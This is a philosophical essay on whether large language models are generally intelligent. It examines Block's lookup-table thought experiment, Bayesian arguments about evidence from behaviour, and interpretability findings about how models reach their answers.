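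This version avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and we can also imagine actors who perfectly fake pain. It is much harder to imagine an actor who perfectly fakes intelligence, because anyone who could do so through every possible conversation would surely have to think. Block designed his machine to keep up this pretence without being intelligent.

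### How the machine works

Suppose the test is an hour-long typed conversation. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might answer as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

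The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. Because it matches the whole conversation so far, it can answer questions such as "What did I just tell you?" A table that matched only the latest sentence would always give that question the same answer.

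Block also describes a more compact version, which stores the conversations as a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening, one reply to each thing the interrogator might say next, and so on until the hour is up. The tree stores each shared beginning only once, but the machine still only looks up the conversation so far and gives the stored reply.

His argument then runs as follows:

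1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, everything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not the capacity to respond sensibly.
5. An intelligent person could have the same capacity. So whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

Block calls the view in the last step *psychologism*. He says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and he expects readers to agree once they know how it works. He supports this with a story about a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he is only passing messages between them. We stop thinking he is a genius when we learn his method, although his moves are just as good as before.

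Block argues that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence to say that the machine isn't intelligent. He points out that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better definition. This seems right. It also means that the argument is only as strong as our confidence that the machine isn't intelligent, and most people are very confident of that.

Block's view allows intelligent beings to work differently from us. He imagines meeting Martians who trade with us, publish in our journals and make films we enjoy, and then discovering that their minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide for that reason that they weren't intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing behaviour as intelligent, but leaves open how many other ways would count.

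A defender of behaviourism could object that typing is only a small part of what people do. Block therefore supposes that the Martians' eyes send their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. Only finitely many such series are possible in an hour, so programmers could list those too, write down a suitable movement for each, and put the list inside a robot. This matters because the Comment's informal definition covers almost all human cognitive tasks, not just conversation.

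### How big the table would be

Suppose a lookup table needs an entry for every possible text of 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, typed on a keyboard with 50 symbols. Each character has 50 possibilities, so there are 50^1000 texts, which is about 10^1699. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and the table would have more entries than that even if the texts were only 48 characters long.

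Most of those texts are gibberish, but the table would still be enormous without them. Block considers an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. The tree version needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so it needs about 10^750 branches if the interrogator contributes half the sentences. On these figures, the tree would have more branches than there are atoms in the universe by the interrogator's sixth sentence.

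LLMs are tiny compared with such a table. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that Jones and Bergen tested, consists of about 405 billion numbers, or roughly 4 × 10^11. That is too few for it to be replying by looking up the conversation in a complete list.

### A hypothesis or a counterexample?

Maudlin brought the lookup table into the dispute over the Comment when he remarked on Daily Nous that a large enough one could handle any task done through a keyboard, though "no one would say such a system is in the least intelligent." A reader then asked him whether some machine might perform so well that he would call it intelligent from its performance alone. Maudlin said no, and gave the table as his reason. He accepted that the table would be bigger than the visible universe, but said this didn't matter because he was "making a conceptual point."

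Chen and colleagues instead treat the idea that LLMs merely return what they have stored as a hypothesis, and count the models' success on new problems as evidence against it. This is a good way to test the hypothesis, but it doesn't answer Maudlin, who never claimed that LLMs are lookup tables.

Suppose someone defines a working clock as one that shows the right time whenever anybody looks at it. A critic points out that a clock stopped at twenty past four would fit this definition if its owner happened to look at it only at that time. This imagined clock is enough to show that the definition leaves out something about how a working clock comes to show the right time. The critic agrees that the clock in your kitchen is ticking, so pointing that out doesn't answer her objection.

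Both sides are therefore partly right, but they are addressing different questions. Evidence that LLMs aren't tables shows that the table gives us no direct reason to deny that LLMs are intelligent, but it doesn't show that the definition is correct. A complete table would also succeed on new problems, since it lists every problem anyone could pose, and this complicates Chen and colleagues' argument. Success on new problems is evidence that an LLM isn't a small table, such as one containing only the training text, but the argument that it isn't a complete table rests on how large that table would have to be.

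Maudlin also claims too much when he tells the same reader that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs "need not be bigger than the visible universe!" This follows only if LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The lookup table example can't show that they are, because an LLM doesn't work like a lookup table.

Chen and colleagues might avoid the counterexample by saying that they aren't defining intelligence. Philosophers disagree about whether Turing was defining it. Block later described Turing's test as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, while Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that Turing was describing how we come to judge that something is intelligent. If Rapaport is right, the table isn't a counterexample to Turing's view, because we could judge the table to be intelligent and be wrong. But Chen and colleagues claim that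 LLMs *have* general intelligence, and to support that claim they need an account of what general intelligence is.

Chen and colleagues would also find it hard to object to imaginary machines in general, since they rely on imagined cases themselves. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they write that "an entity that responds accurately to any question", but never moves, "would be regarded as profoundly intelligent." A lookup table with accurate entries fits this description, which makes the problem worse. Perhaps people would change their minds about this entity if they found a table inside it, but that would mean that accurate answers aren't enough for intelligence.

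### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Many people's first reaction is that we can't learn anything from imagining a machine that couldn't exist. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this objection in 2007 and again in 2014 by working out how long a conversation a memorising machine could handle under the laws of physics. He concluded that the limit is too short for a Turing test. So if a machine of any realistic size passes a proper test, it must be doing something other than looking up answers.

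Shieber compares the Turing test to what computer scientists call an interactive proof. Suppose a friend says she can taste the difference between two colas, and you doubt it. Thirty times, you pour her one at random, and she names it correctly every time. The chance of doing this by guessing is less than one in a billion, so you have excellent grounds for believing her, though not a strictly logical proof. Shieber argues that passing a Turing test can likewise be excellent evidence that a machine has a general ability to respond sensibly and that it stores this ability compactly, in far less space than a list of answers would need.

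Block had already replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is. He added that it might even be physically possible. If matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible, the whole list could fit inside something the size of a human head, and creatures as small as electrons could record it. This is a bit fanciful. Block's better point is that the limits on storage come from physics, and it would be odd if whether something thinks depended on how finely matter divides.

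I'd be wrong to pick a single winner here, because Shieber and Block are answering different questions.

Shieber's reply is convincing about what we can conclude when a real machine passes a real test, and it gives Chen and colleagues good reason to treat behaviour as evidence. But the size of the table is irrelevant to Block's question of what intelligence consists in.

A definition of intelligence could require compactness. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion. This excludes the table, but Block points out that it also gives up behaviourism, because how much a system searches is a fact about its internal workings.

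Block thinks the amendment fails. If an intelligent system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our own methods may only delay it long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, some cleverly shortened table might qualify too. He also imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It wouldn't need to search an exploding list, but Block says it would still "arguably" be unintelligent. This example is much less persuasive than the table, because the calculation would track everything that happens in your brain, including whatever makes you intelligent.

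### Could a table really do the job?

Another reply is that the table wouldn't behave intelligently. It couldn't discuss this morning's news, because its programmers finished before the news came out. Block answers that not knowing the news doesn't make something stupid, and that the programmers could make the table imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. A table that only types also couldn't report whether it is raining outside the window, but the robot version could, because its list includes what the robot sees.

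The table also has no answers after its hour ends. Programmers can make a longer table, but any given table has a limit, and one might think that intelligence doesn't. Block replies that people have limits too, since few of us could keep going through a test that lasted ninety years. Perhaps we would go on indefinitely if it weren't for death, boredom and limited memory, but a behaviourist can't say so, because that would mean describing the mechanisms inside us and what interferes with them.

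In 2014 the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a subtler objection, that philosophers were too casual about where the table comes from. It has to cover every conversation, so a collection of tricks won't do. People shouldn't fill it in by acting out all the replies either, because then real thinkers would have produced every answer. McDermott suggested that the table might instead come from a computer model of a human mind. Programmers often make software faster by storing results in advance, and an automatic process could do this to the model repeatedly until only a table was left. He argued that if we would credit the model with mental states, we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table has them too, since it is only an optimised version of the same program.

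McDermott is right that we should ask where the answers came from. But his optimised program is the same as the original only in that it gives the same results. A calculator that works out the sine of an angle and one that reads it from a stored list also give the same results, but only the first works out the answer when you press the button. If the model of the mind thought, it did so while the process was filling in the table. Reading out the entries later seems more like playing a recording. So McDermott doesn't show that the table thinks, though he does weaken the idea that it obviously has nothing to do with thought.

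### Whose intelligence is it?

Block and Maudlin both say that the intelligence the table displays belongs to its programmers. This explains why its conversation is so impressive. If the table makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it there.

An obvious objection is that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its makers, since people make all machines. Block replies that we might one day build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is her own even though her parents did a great deal to produce it. The difference is whether the makers supplied the answers or the means of finding them. An LLM is unlike the table by this standard, because it can produce a sentence that nobody wrote down for it. It is harder to say how much the LLM owes to the people who wrote its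 training text.

A defender of the Comment could accept all this and reply that the behaviour was still a reliable sign of intelligence, but the intelligence was the programmers'. This reply supports the inference from intelligent behaviour to intelligence *somewhere*, but not the definition, which attributes general intelligence to the system that performs the tasks.

The objection does not depend on Maudlin's remark that only the programmers are intelligent, though the remark helps us picture the case. In a footnote, Block supposes that the machine came into existence by a cosmic accident, complete with all its sensible conversations. It would then have no programmers, but it would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only match inputs and read out stored replies.

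### Accepting that the table thinks

The boldest reply is that the table *is* intelligent. Pelczar (2026) defends this view in detail in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

Pelczar describes a version of Blockhead with a human body. Surgeons remove your brain and connect your nerves by radio to a computer with a vast set of spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible state of your senses, the movement your body makes in response, and the number of the sheet to open next. Switching sheets lets Blockhead learn, because the same sight can lead to a different action later. The entries make your body behave exactly as it would have with your brain in charge. According to Pelczar, this Blockhead has the same beliefs, desires and intelligence as you. He also argues that, given the laws of nature, it would have the same conscious experiences.

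Pelczar calls his general position input-output functionalism. On this view, what matters is how the signals leaving a brain depend on the signals entering it, and the wiring in between can take any form. The view is close to behaviourism but differs from its simple form on cases such as complete paralysis. A completely paralysed person has no dispositions to move, so a simple behaviourist has to say that she has no beliefs. Pelczar can say that she has the same beliefs as before, because her brain would still send out the same signals even though nothing receives them.

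One of his arguments is that the direct cause of our behaving as believers and desirers do is our beliefs and desires. The direct cause of this behaviour is also the brain's input-output features, so beliefs and desires are input-output features. The weak point is the claim that input-output features cause the behaviour. When we say that Anna took an umbrella because she thought it would rain, we seem to be explaining *why* the sight of dark clouds led her to pick up an umbrella. An input-output feature is just the fact that the sight led to the action, so it can't explain why it did.

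Pelczar's other argument is about evolution. He says that brains evolved to think, and that natural selection favoured them for what they make bodies do, which depends on their inputs and outputs. He concludes that thinking is a matter of inputs and outputs. But natural selection also favoured stomachs for the nutrients they help to deliver, and digestion is the breaking down of food, not just the delivery of nutrients. A bag that released ready-made nutrients after every meal might keep an animal alive without digesting anything. Pelczar admits that his argument doesn't settle the matter, and that thinking might also depend on how a brain does its job.

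Pelczar's replies to objections are stronger. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson deny that Blockhead thinks because it is static. Somebody has written down all its possible responses in advance, and only its current place in the list changes. Pelczar asks us to imagine a demon who wrote down every possible state of Pelczar's brain before he was born, and who now moves his brain from each state to the next by consulting the notebook. Surely Pelczar would still have a mind. This shows that having a script isn't by itself a problem. But the demon's victim still has a whole brain, with billions of neurons in a particular state at each moment, while Blockhead has only its current place in a list, so someone who thinks that the inner state matters can distinguish the two.

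Pelczar also argues that inefficiency can't be why Blockhead has no mind. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep their bodies at a workable temperature, but both do it. Perhaps Blockhead thinks too, only very wastefully. This is a good objection to making compactness part of what intelligence is, but it doesn't affect Shieber's use of compactness as evidence.

Chen and colleagues could adopt Pelczar's view and say that their definition isn't too broad, because the table really is intelligent. But this wouldn't show that existing LLMs are intelligent. His view is that a system whose inputs and outputs match those of a human brain has a human mind, and no LLM comes close to matching a whole brain. Pelczar doesn't think we can yet judge whether existing LLMs have thoughts, though he thinks we should take the possibility seriously.

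Accepting the table as intelligent would also undermine their appeal to clear cases. Nearly everyone agrees that a lookup table has no intelligence, so they would need to explain why we should trust people's reactions to the pocket calculator but not to the table. This is less of a problem for Pelczar, because he relies mainly on arguments about what beliefs do and why brains evolved.

### What a functionalist can say

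Most functionalists don't have to accept that the table thinks, because they define a belief partly by its connections with other inner states. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists accuse behaviourists of being too liberal about what has a mind.

Nothing in the lookup table does what a belief does in a person. Suppose you ask Anna whether it will rain, whether she'll take an umbrella, and whether the cricket match will go ahead. One belief helps to produce all three answers. If you convince her that the forecast was wrong, all three change, along with her answers to hundreds of questions you didn't ask. The table stores each answer as a separate entry. The programmers can make the entries consistent, but if somebody altered the one about the umbrella, the one about the cricket match would stay the same.

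The table below shows which systems would have a mind under each of the views Pelczar describes, including *organicism*, the view that only living things have minds.

| View | Giant lookup table in a robot | Silicon copy of a brain's organisation in a robot | Completely paralysed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input-output functionalism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mainstream functionalism | No | Yes | Yes |
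| Organicism | No | No | Yes |

Mainstream functionalism gives the answers most people would probably want, though the silicon copy is more controversial than the other two cases. It also fits the Comment's claim that intelligence doesn't depend on being made of the same stuff as us. Chen and colleagues could therefore say that general intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities *that come from the right kind of inner organisation*. This definition excludes the table, and it may be what they already meant by "abilities".

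But including inner organisation in the definition of general intelligence makes it harder to judge machines without looking inside them, as Chen and colleagues want us to do. Good answers would no longer be enough to show that a machine is generally intelligent. We would also need some reason to think that the right organisation produced them, which could come from what we know about the machine's origins or from studying its workings.

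They would also have to say which internal organisation is the right one. If they required one very like ours, they would exclude Block's Martians and bring back the demand for similarity to humans that they had set aside. They could instead require only that the system not simply look up its answers. LLMs would pass easily, but so would some unimpressive machines. Block suggests one that combines a modest stock of ready-made conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It does more than look things up, and in a long test it might do about as well as a bored person who keeps complaining about it. Hardly anyone would call this machine intelligent, so a condition that excludes only pure lookup is too weak.

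## Does knowing how a machine was made change what its behaviour shows?

Even if intelligence depends on what goes on inside a system, behaviour could be our best evidence of it. An employer doesn't need to scan an applicant's brain to find out whether they can think. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they ask us to judge machines as we judge other people. Their parity argument is that LLMs now say and do the same sort of things as people, so it would be unfair to demand more of LLMs than of people.

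Turing had used a similar idea in 1950 against the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson held that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard you could be sure only of your own mind. He said that instead of arguing about other people's minds, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks."

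Hardly anyone rejects the parity argument's principle that we should use the same standards of evidence for people and machines. But the argument also relies on the claim that we judge people only by their behaviour, which seems to be wrong. If you see a stranger asleep on a train, you don't doubt that he has general intelligence, although he has done nothing intelligent in front of you. You know that he is human, and you know a lot about what humans can do. Chen and colleagues complain that we ask for less evidence from a person than from an LLM, but we do so because we already have good reason to expect the person to be intelligent.

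### Real and artificial fruit

Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that knowledge of how a machine was made is evidence too, and that it would be a mistake to ignore it. An inference to the best explanation must consider everything relevant we know, a rule the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the requirement of total evidence. Suppose a student writes an excellent essay in an exam. You can infer a lot about her from it if she worked alone, but much less from the same essay if she had a phone under the desk.

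Maudlin's main comparison is with fruit in a grocery shop, where he can usually tell at a glance whether something grew on a plant. If he learned that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit, and that he might be looking at some of it, a glance would no longer be enough. An apple would look the same as before, but he would know of another way it could have come to look like that.

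He points out that LLMs did not grow up or go to school, and that a large team of engineers built them. He would find it much more plausible to infer intelligence from the behaviour of a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. This distinction is reasonable because the alien's ancestors did not survive by sounding like us, so if the alien talks sensibly, it is unlikely to be imitating human talk. LLMs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so we should expect one to produce human-sounding text whether or not it is intelligent.

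People who make wax apples copy the colour and shape of real ones, so colour and shape are no longer good evidence, but biting into the apple is still a good test. A pleasant conversation with an LLM is like the colour. A correct answer to a question that no human has answered is more like the taste, and could restore our confidence, because there was no human answer to copy. Maudlin also holds that, given what we know about LLMs, we cannot at present infer intelligence from their behaviour. This does not follow from his principle alone, because it also depends on how well the rival explanation fits the particular things that LLMs do.

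### Putting numbers on the argument

Some simple arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. According to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence:

odds of intelligence after seeing the behaviour = odds before × (chance of the behaviour with intelligence ÷ chance of the behaviour without it)

Suppose we start with even odds that a system is intelligent, and that an intelligent system would have a 90% chance of behaving as this one does. If we know of no other likely source for the behaviour, we might give an unintelligent system a 0.1% chance of producing it. The odds that the system is intelligent are then 900 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. Now suppose we learn that engineers trained the system on human text until it produced similar text. We might raise the chance that an unintelligent system would behave this way to 50%. The odds of intelligence then fall to 1.8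 to 1, or about 64%, although the behaviour is the same.

These figures are only illustrations, but they show that Maudlin's reasoning need not involve prejudice. Someone can apply the same rule to people and machines and reach different conclusions because she knows different things about them.

The figure of 0.5 depends on the task, though. It may be reasonable for small talk, or for an exam question much like thousands in the training text, but it is far too high for a problem whose solution nobody has written down. If a system without intelligence would solve such a problem only once in a hundred attempts, success gives odds of 90 to 1.

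We also have to be sure that the problem was new. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the solution was somewhere in the training text, and that if it was, a system without intelligence would produce it half the time. The system's chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.108, and the odds drop to about 8 to 1.

| What we know | Chance of success with intelligence | Chance without it | Odds of intelligence |
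|---|---|---|---|
| No other likely source of the behaviour | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 to 1 |
| Training on human text, familiar task | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Training on human text, certainly new problem | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 to 1 |
| Training on human text, probably new problem | 0.9 | 0.108 | About 8 to 1 |

AI has had both kinds of success on mathematical problems. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a sixty-year-old Erdős problem about sets of numbers. ChatGPT came up with the main step, and leading mathematicians checked it. But researchers whose paper on other Erdős problems was mentioned on Leiter Reports warned that such solutions may not be new. People had announced AI solutions to four of those problems as new when mathematicians had already published solutions. The researchers thought that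 even their own apparently new solutions might have been found years ago and never published.

Solving two new problems would turn 90 to 1 into 8,100 to 1 only if an unintelligent system that solved the first were no more likely to solve the second. But whatever allowed it to solve one might well help it solve the next. The starting odds matter too. Someone who starts at 99 to 1 against machine intelligence and accepts the figure of 90 ends up with slightly worse than even odds of intelligence.

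The hardest number to choose is the chance of success *without* intelligence. The figure of 0.01 is sensible if the only alternative to intelligence is copying. But a chess program regularly finds good moves in positions that nobody has seen, and almost nobody thinks it has general intelligence. Perhaps some much broader process could solve new problems in many fields and still lack intelligence. How likely this is depends on what intelligence requires. Such a process is impossible if intelligence is just reliable success in many fields, but it may be quite likely if intelligence requires a certain kind of inner working. We therefore can't use the calculation to decide whether the Comment's definition is too broad, because we have to settle that before we can fill in the numbers.

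### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse the Comment of redefining AGI. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from fundamentally different processes, which they call a central insight of cognitive psychology. The lookup table already shows that this is possible, so the question here is whether it is true of LLMs.

Their evidence that it is comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), a study co-written by Quattrociocchi of how models and people judge news websites. The researchers first gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages, asked whether each site was reliable, and compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against published criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the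 reliable ones, and two models judged about a third of those unreliable.

The models also did surprisingly well when they saw only a site's web address. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the page. GPT-4o mini barely benefited from the page, scoring 0.77 without it and 0.79 with it. To Loru and colleagues, this suggests that the models rely partly on associations they learned in training. That seems likely, but people also rely on memory when they distrust a tabloid before opening it, and we don't usually conclude that they are incapable of judgement.

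The second part compared a model directly with people. Fifty volunteers in Rome, none trained in assessing sources, each examined six Italian news sites. They chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and then said whether the site was reliable. A group of software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. Loru and colleagues could compare the results for 27 sites.

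Both the volunteers and the agents usually ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also tended to put transparency about ownership in their top three, while the volunteers often put it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models use patterns of words and statistical associations in place of contextual reasoning.

This is weaker support than Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus suggest. They say that the models often matched human evaluators' verdicts while using different criteria, but in the direct comparison the verdicts did not match. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers trusted. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, while the agents at least identified all the unreliable sites. Loru and colleagues also note that the agents' priorities on ownership were closer to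 those of professional fact-checkers. The agents therefore differed from the untrained volunteers partly because they were more like trained evaluators.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also say that people withheld judgement when evidence was poor, while models remained confident. The main text of the study reports no measure of confidence for either group, and the volunteers had to answer yes or no. More importantly, Loru and colleagues did not look inside the models. They inferred how the models reached their verdicts from other outputs, namely the criteria the models ranked and the keywords they gave as explanations. If outputs are poor evidence of process, then the study also has poor evidence of how the models reached their verdicts.

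A model's mistakes can be more revealing than its right answers, but they need interpreting too. A reader of Leiter Reports described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The models drew good possums but placed the labels roughly at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. The reader thought this showed that the models know text but not the world. Another reader, who works on computer vision, replied that developers had probably added the part that handles images to an existing language model, and that the two were badly connected. Both explanations fit the drawings, so choosing between them requires looking at how the models work.

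### Do we know the mechanism?

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci thinks we know enough about how LLMs work to settle the matter. In *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to Nature, he objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as black boxes to be judged by their output. He argues that only the human mind is a black box, since we don't fully understand how it works and have no explanation of people's behaviour that leaves intelligence out. He says LLMs work by "statistical optimization of token prediction" (a token is a word or part of a word), and he thinks this is enough to explain what they do without adding intelligence.

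In the calculation above, Vannacci puts the chance that an LLM would behave this way without intelligence close to 1, so the odds stay about even whatever the LLM does. But this works only if the mechanism is not itself a form of intelligence. Electric currents explain everything a pocket calculator does, but it still adds, and the currents are how it does so. To show that token prediction is a rival explanation to intelligence, Vannacci needs to say why a system couldn't predict tokens by being intelligent.

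He also needs to say which mechanism he means, because the word could refer to an LLM's training objective, its architecture or the computation it has learned. The training objective is the score that training is meant to improve. Predicting the next token is the objective only in the first stage of training. Later, as a commenter on Leiter Reports pointed out, developers reward models for solving problems correctly, so even the objective is no longer simply to continue a text as a human would.

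The architecture is the layout of the network, including how many layers it has and how information passes between them. The developers know it exactly because they designed it, and they can also read all the billions of numbers that training produced. Nobody can do anything similar with a living brain. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer statement in Italian, Vannacci says that a system whose architecture and objective we know is complex, not mysterious, and he is right as far as the architecture goes.

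The learned computation is what the finished network does with those numbers when somebody types a question. No engineer designed it. Training changes the numbers in small steps and keeps the changes that improve the score, so the developers can know the objective and the architecture without knowing how the network produces its answers. Similarly, a biologist can know that natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring without knowing how a bat finds moths in the dark.

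One well-studied example is the induction head, a part of a network that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described in 2022. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared on the first page, it makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". The researchers found that induction heads form quite suddenly, early in training, and that the models get better at using earlier text at about the same time. The models' computation changed even though their objective and architecture stayed the same.

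*Against LLM Reductionism* concludes that training on next-token prediction deeply affects what LLMs produce but doesn't tell us how they function or which abilities such training can lead to. Vannacci anticipates this point and argues that our ignorance about human thought doesn't make us ignorant about systems we built. That is true, but the reason to think we are partly ignorant about LLMs is that researchers can see every number in a model and still have to run experiments to find out what those numbers do.

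Chen and colleagues also answer the complaint that LLMs are merely statistical with the claim quoted in the title of the blog post *To what extent is it true that “All intelligence, human or artificial, must extract structure from correlational data”?* If the claim is true, using statistics can't disqualify a machine from being intelligent, since people learn from correlations too. But fitting a straight line to a year's temperatures also extracts structure from data, and nobody calls that intelligent. Whether a system is intelligent therefore depends on which structure it extracts and what it can do with it.

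### What researchers have found inside

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network do. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for it from parts that are easier to understand, and used the substitute to trace how features lead to an answer. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers then tested their explanations by changing features in the model itself and checking whether its answer changed as expected.

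When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had used the state as an intermediate step, and the same step worked with a different state. In another test, the model was writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", became active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line with a different ending. So a model that produces one token at a time can prepare for the last word of a line before starting the line, which most people would not expect from the description "predicting the next token".

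Their study of addition gives some support to each side. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, partly from a memorised table of how pairs of digits combine. When they asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught at school. That explanation was plausible but did not match what the model had done, so anyone judging the model only by its conversation would have been misled about its method.

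The study has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. The substitute model may also sometimes reach an answer differently from the original.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked whether models judge different matters with separate specialised parts or with one general resource. They examined the internal activity of several LLMs and found that judgements about what is good and what is true lay mostly along a single dimension. When they shifted the activity along that dimension, the models gave reasons that fit the new verdict, even when this made them less accurate.

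This result counts against the claim in a Scientific American article that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place," because a dimension inside these models tracks whether they accept a claim. But accepting a claim is different from its being true, and a dimension that mixes the true with the good is a poor guide to either. Critics who say that LLMs only simulate judgement may also welcome the finding that reasons follow the verdict, though people also think up reasons for decisions they have already made. Lu and colleagues' method shows that this dimension influences the models' judgements, but not that it alone determines them.

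Other work shows that a system can give accurate answers without having learned the principle behind them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, on simulated orbits of planets. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on each planet, to test whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. The forces it predicted did not fit Newton's law, and the formulas that fitted them best made no physical sense and differed between sets of solar systems. This was a small network trained only on orbits, so the result may not apply to a large language model. But it is a case in which success on new examples came from something less general than that success suggested.

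These studies and Gurnee and colleagues' evidence of a shared internal workspace make it hard to accept that token prediction completely explains what LLMs do, or that good answers are enough to show what produced them. Under Maudlin's principle, we must count this evidence, some of which favours the LLMs, along with the facts about engineers and training text.

### Would complete neuroscience disqualify people?

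Vannacci says that to establish AGI, we would need evidence that a system's cognitive behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone," though he does not claim that AGI is impossible. Suppose that in some future century, neuroscientists can trace every word you say back through the activity of your neurons. Your behaviour would then be fully accounted for by a known mechanism. If Vannacci's standard applied to people, learning how your intelligence works would take away our reason for calling you intelligent.

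What we are justified in believing can depend on what we know, as Maudlin's comparison with fruit shows, but this does not answer the objection. He imagined learning that some of the fruit might be fake. Gaining a complete neuroscience would be more like learning how apples grow, which gives nobody a reason to doubt that they are apples.

Vannacci has a better reply. He says that people are a special case because we formed the concept of intelligence from human beings. When scientists discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge, they didn't conclude that lightning had never existed. In the same way, a complete account of the human brain would explain human intelligence, and nobody would take it as proof that we have none. We did not form the concept from LLMs, so we have no similar guarantee that they are intelligent.

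This reply protects people, but it changes the test for machines. To decide whether a flash made in a laboratory is a small bolt of lightning, we compare it with what lightning turned out to be. We don't ask whether the flash does anything that the equipment can't explain. No computer could pass a test that required this, since its program, inputs and hardware account for everything it does. Vannacci presumably wants a test that some machine could pass, so he should ask, as Maudlin does, whether the machine's mechanism is relevantly like ours.

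Vannacci may instead mean something narrower by "known generative mechanism", such as stringing together words that often occur together. A machine could then pass by doing more than that, and using Texas as an intermediate step to get from Dallas to Austin looks like a modest example. Vannacci would have to treat such results as evidence against his explanation, instead of counting whatever researchers find as part of the mechanism he already knew about.

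Comparing mechanisms will be difficult, partly because we know so little about our own. We would also have to decide which similarities matter. Claude arrives at "Austin" in a way that resembles how a person might work out the answer. It adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and dealing with the last digit separately, which is unlike what children write on paper, though many adults do the same. Knowing more about brains and LLMs would reveal more similarities and differences, but we would still need an account of intelligence to decide which of them count.

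## Is a perfect imitation of intelligence still only an imitation?

Feser's account of intelligence is meant to identify which similarities count. He thinks no computer could satisfy it, even one whose answers were never worse than a person's. If he is right, the Comment's definition is too broad in a particularly serious way, because it would count a perfect imitation as intelligent and no test of the system's answers could reveal the mistake.

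### What follows from intelligence and what it is

Feser's third objection is that the definition describes the effects of intelligence and not intelligence itself. Medieval philosophers distinguished a thing's *essence*, which makes it the kind of thing it is, from its *proper accidents*, which are features it has because of its essence. Feser uses water as his example. Water is clear, and it is liquid at room temperature, but these features don't make it water. It has them because it consists of H2O, which is at least part of its essence. Something with a different essence can have the same features, and he mentions heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. (Pure alcohol might be a better example, since many people would call heavy water a kind of water.)

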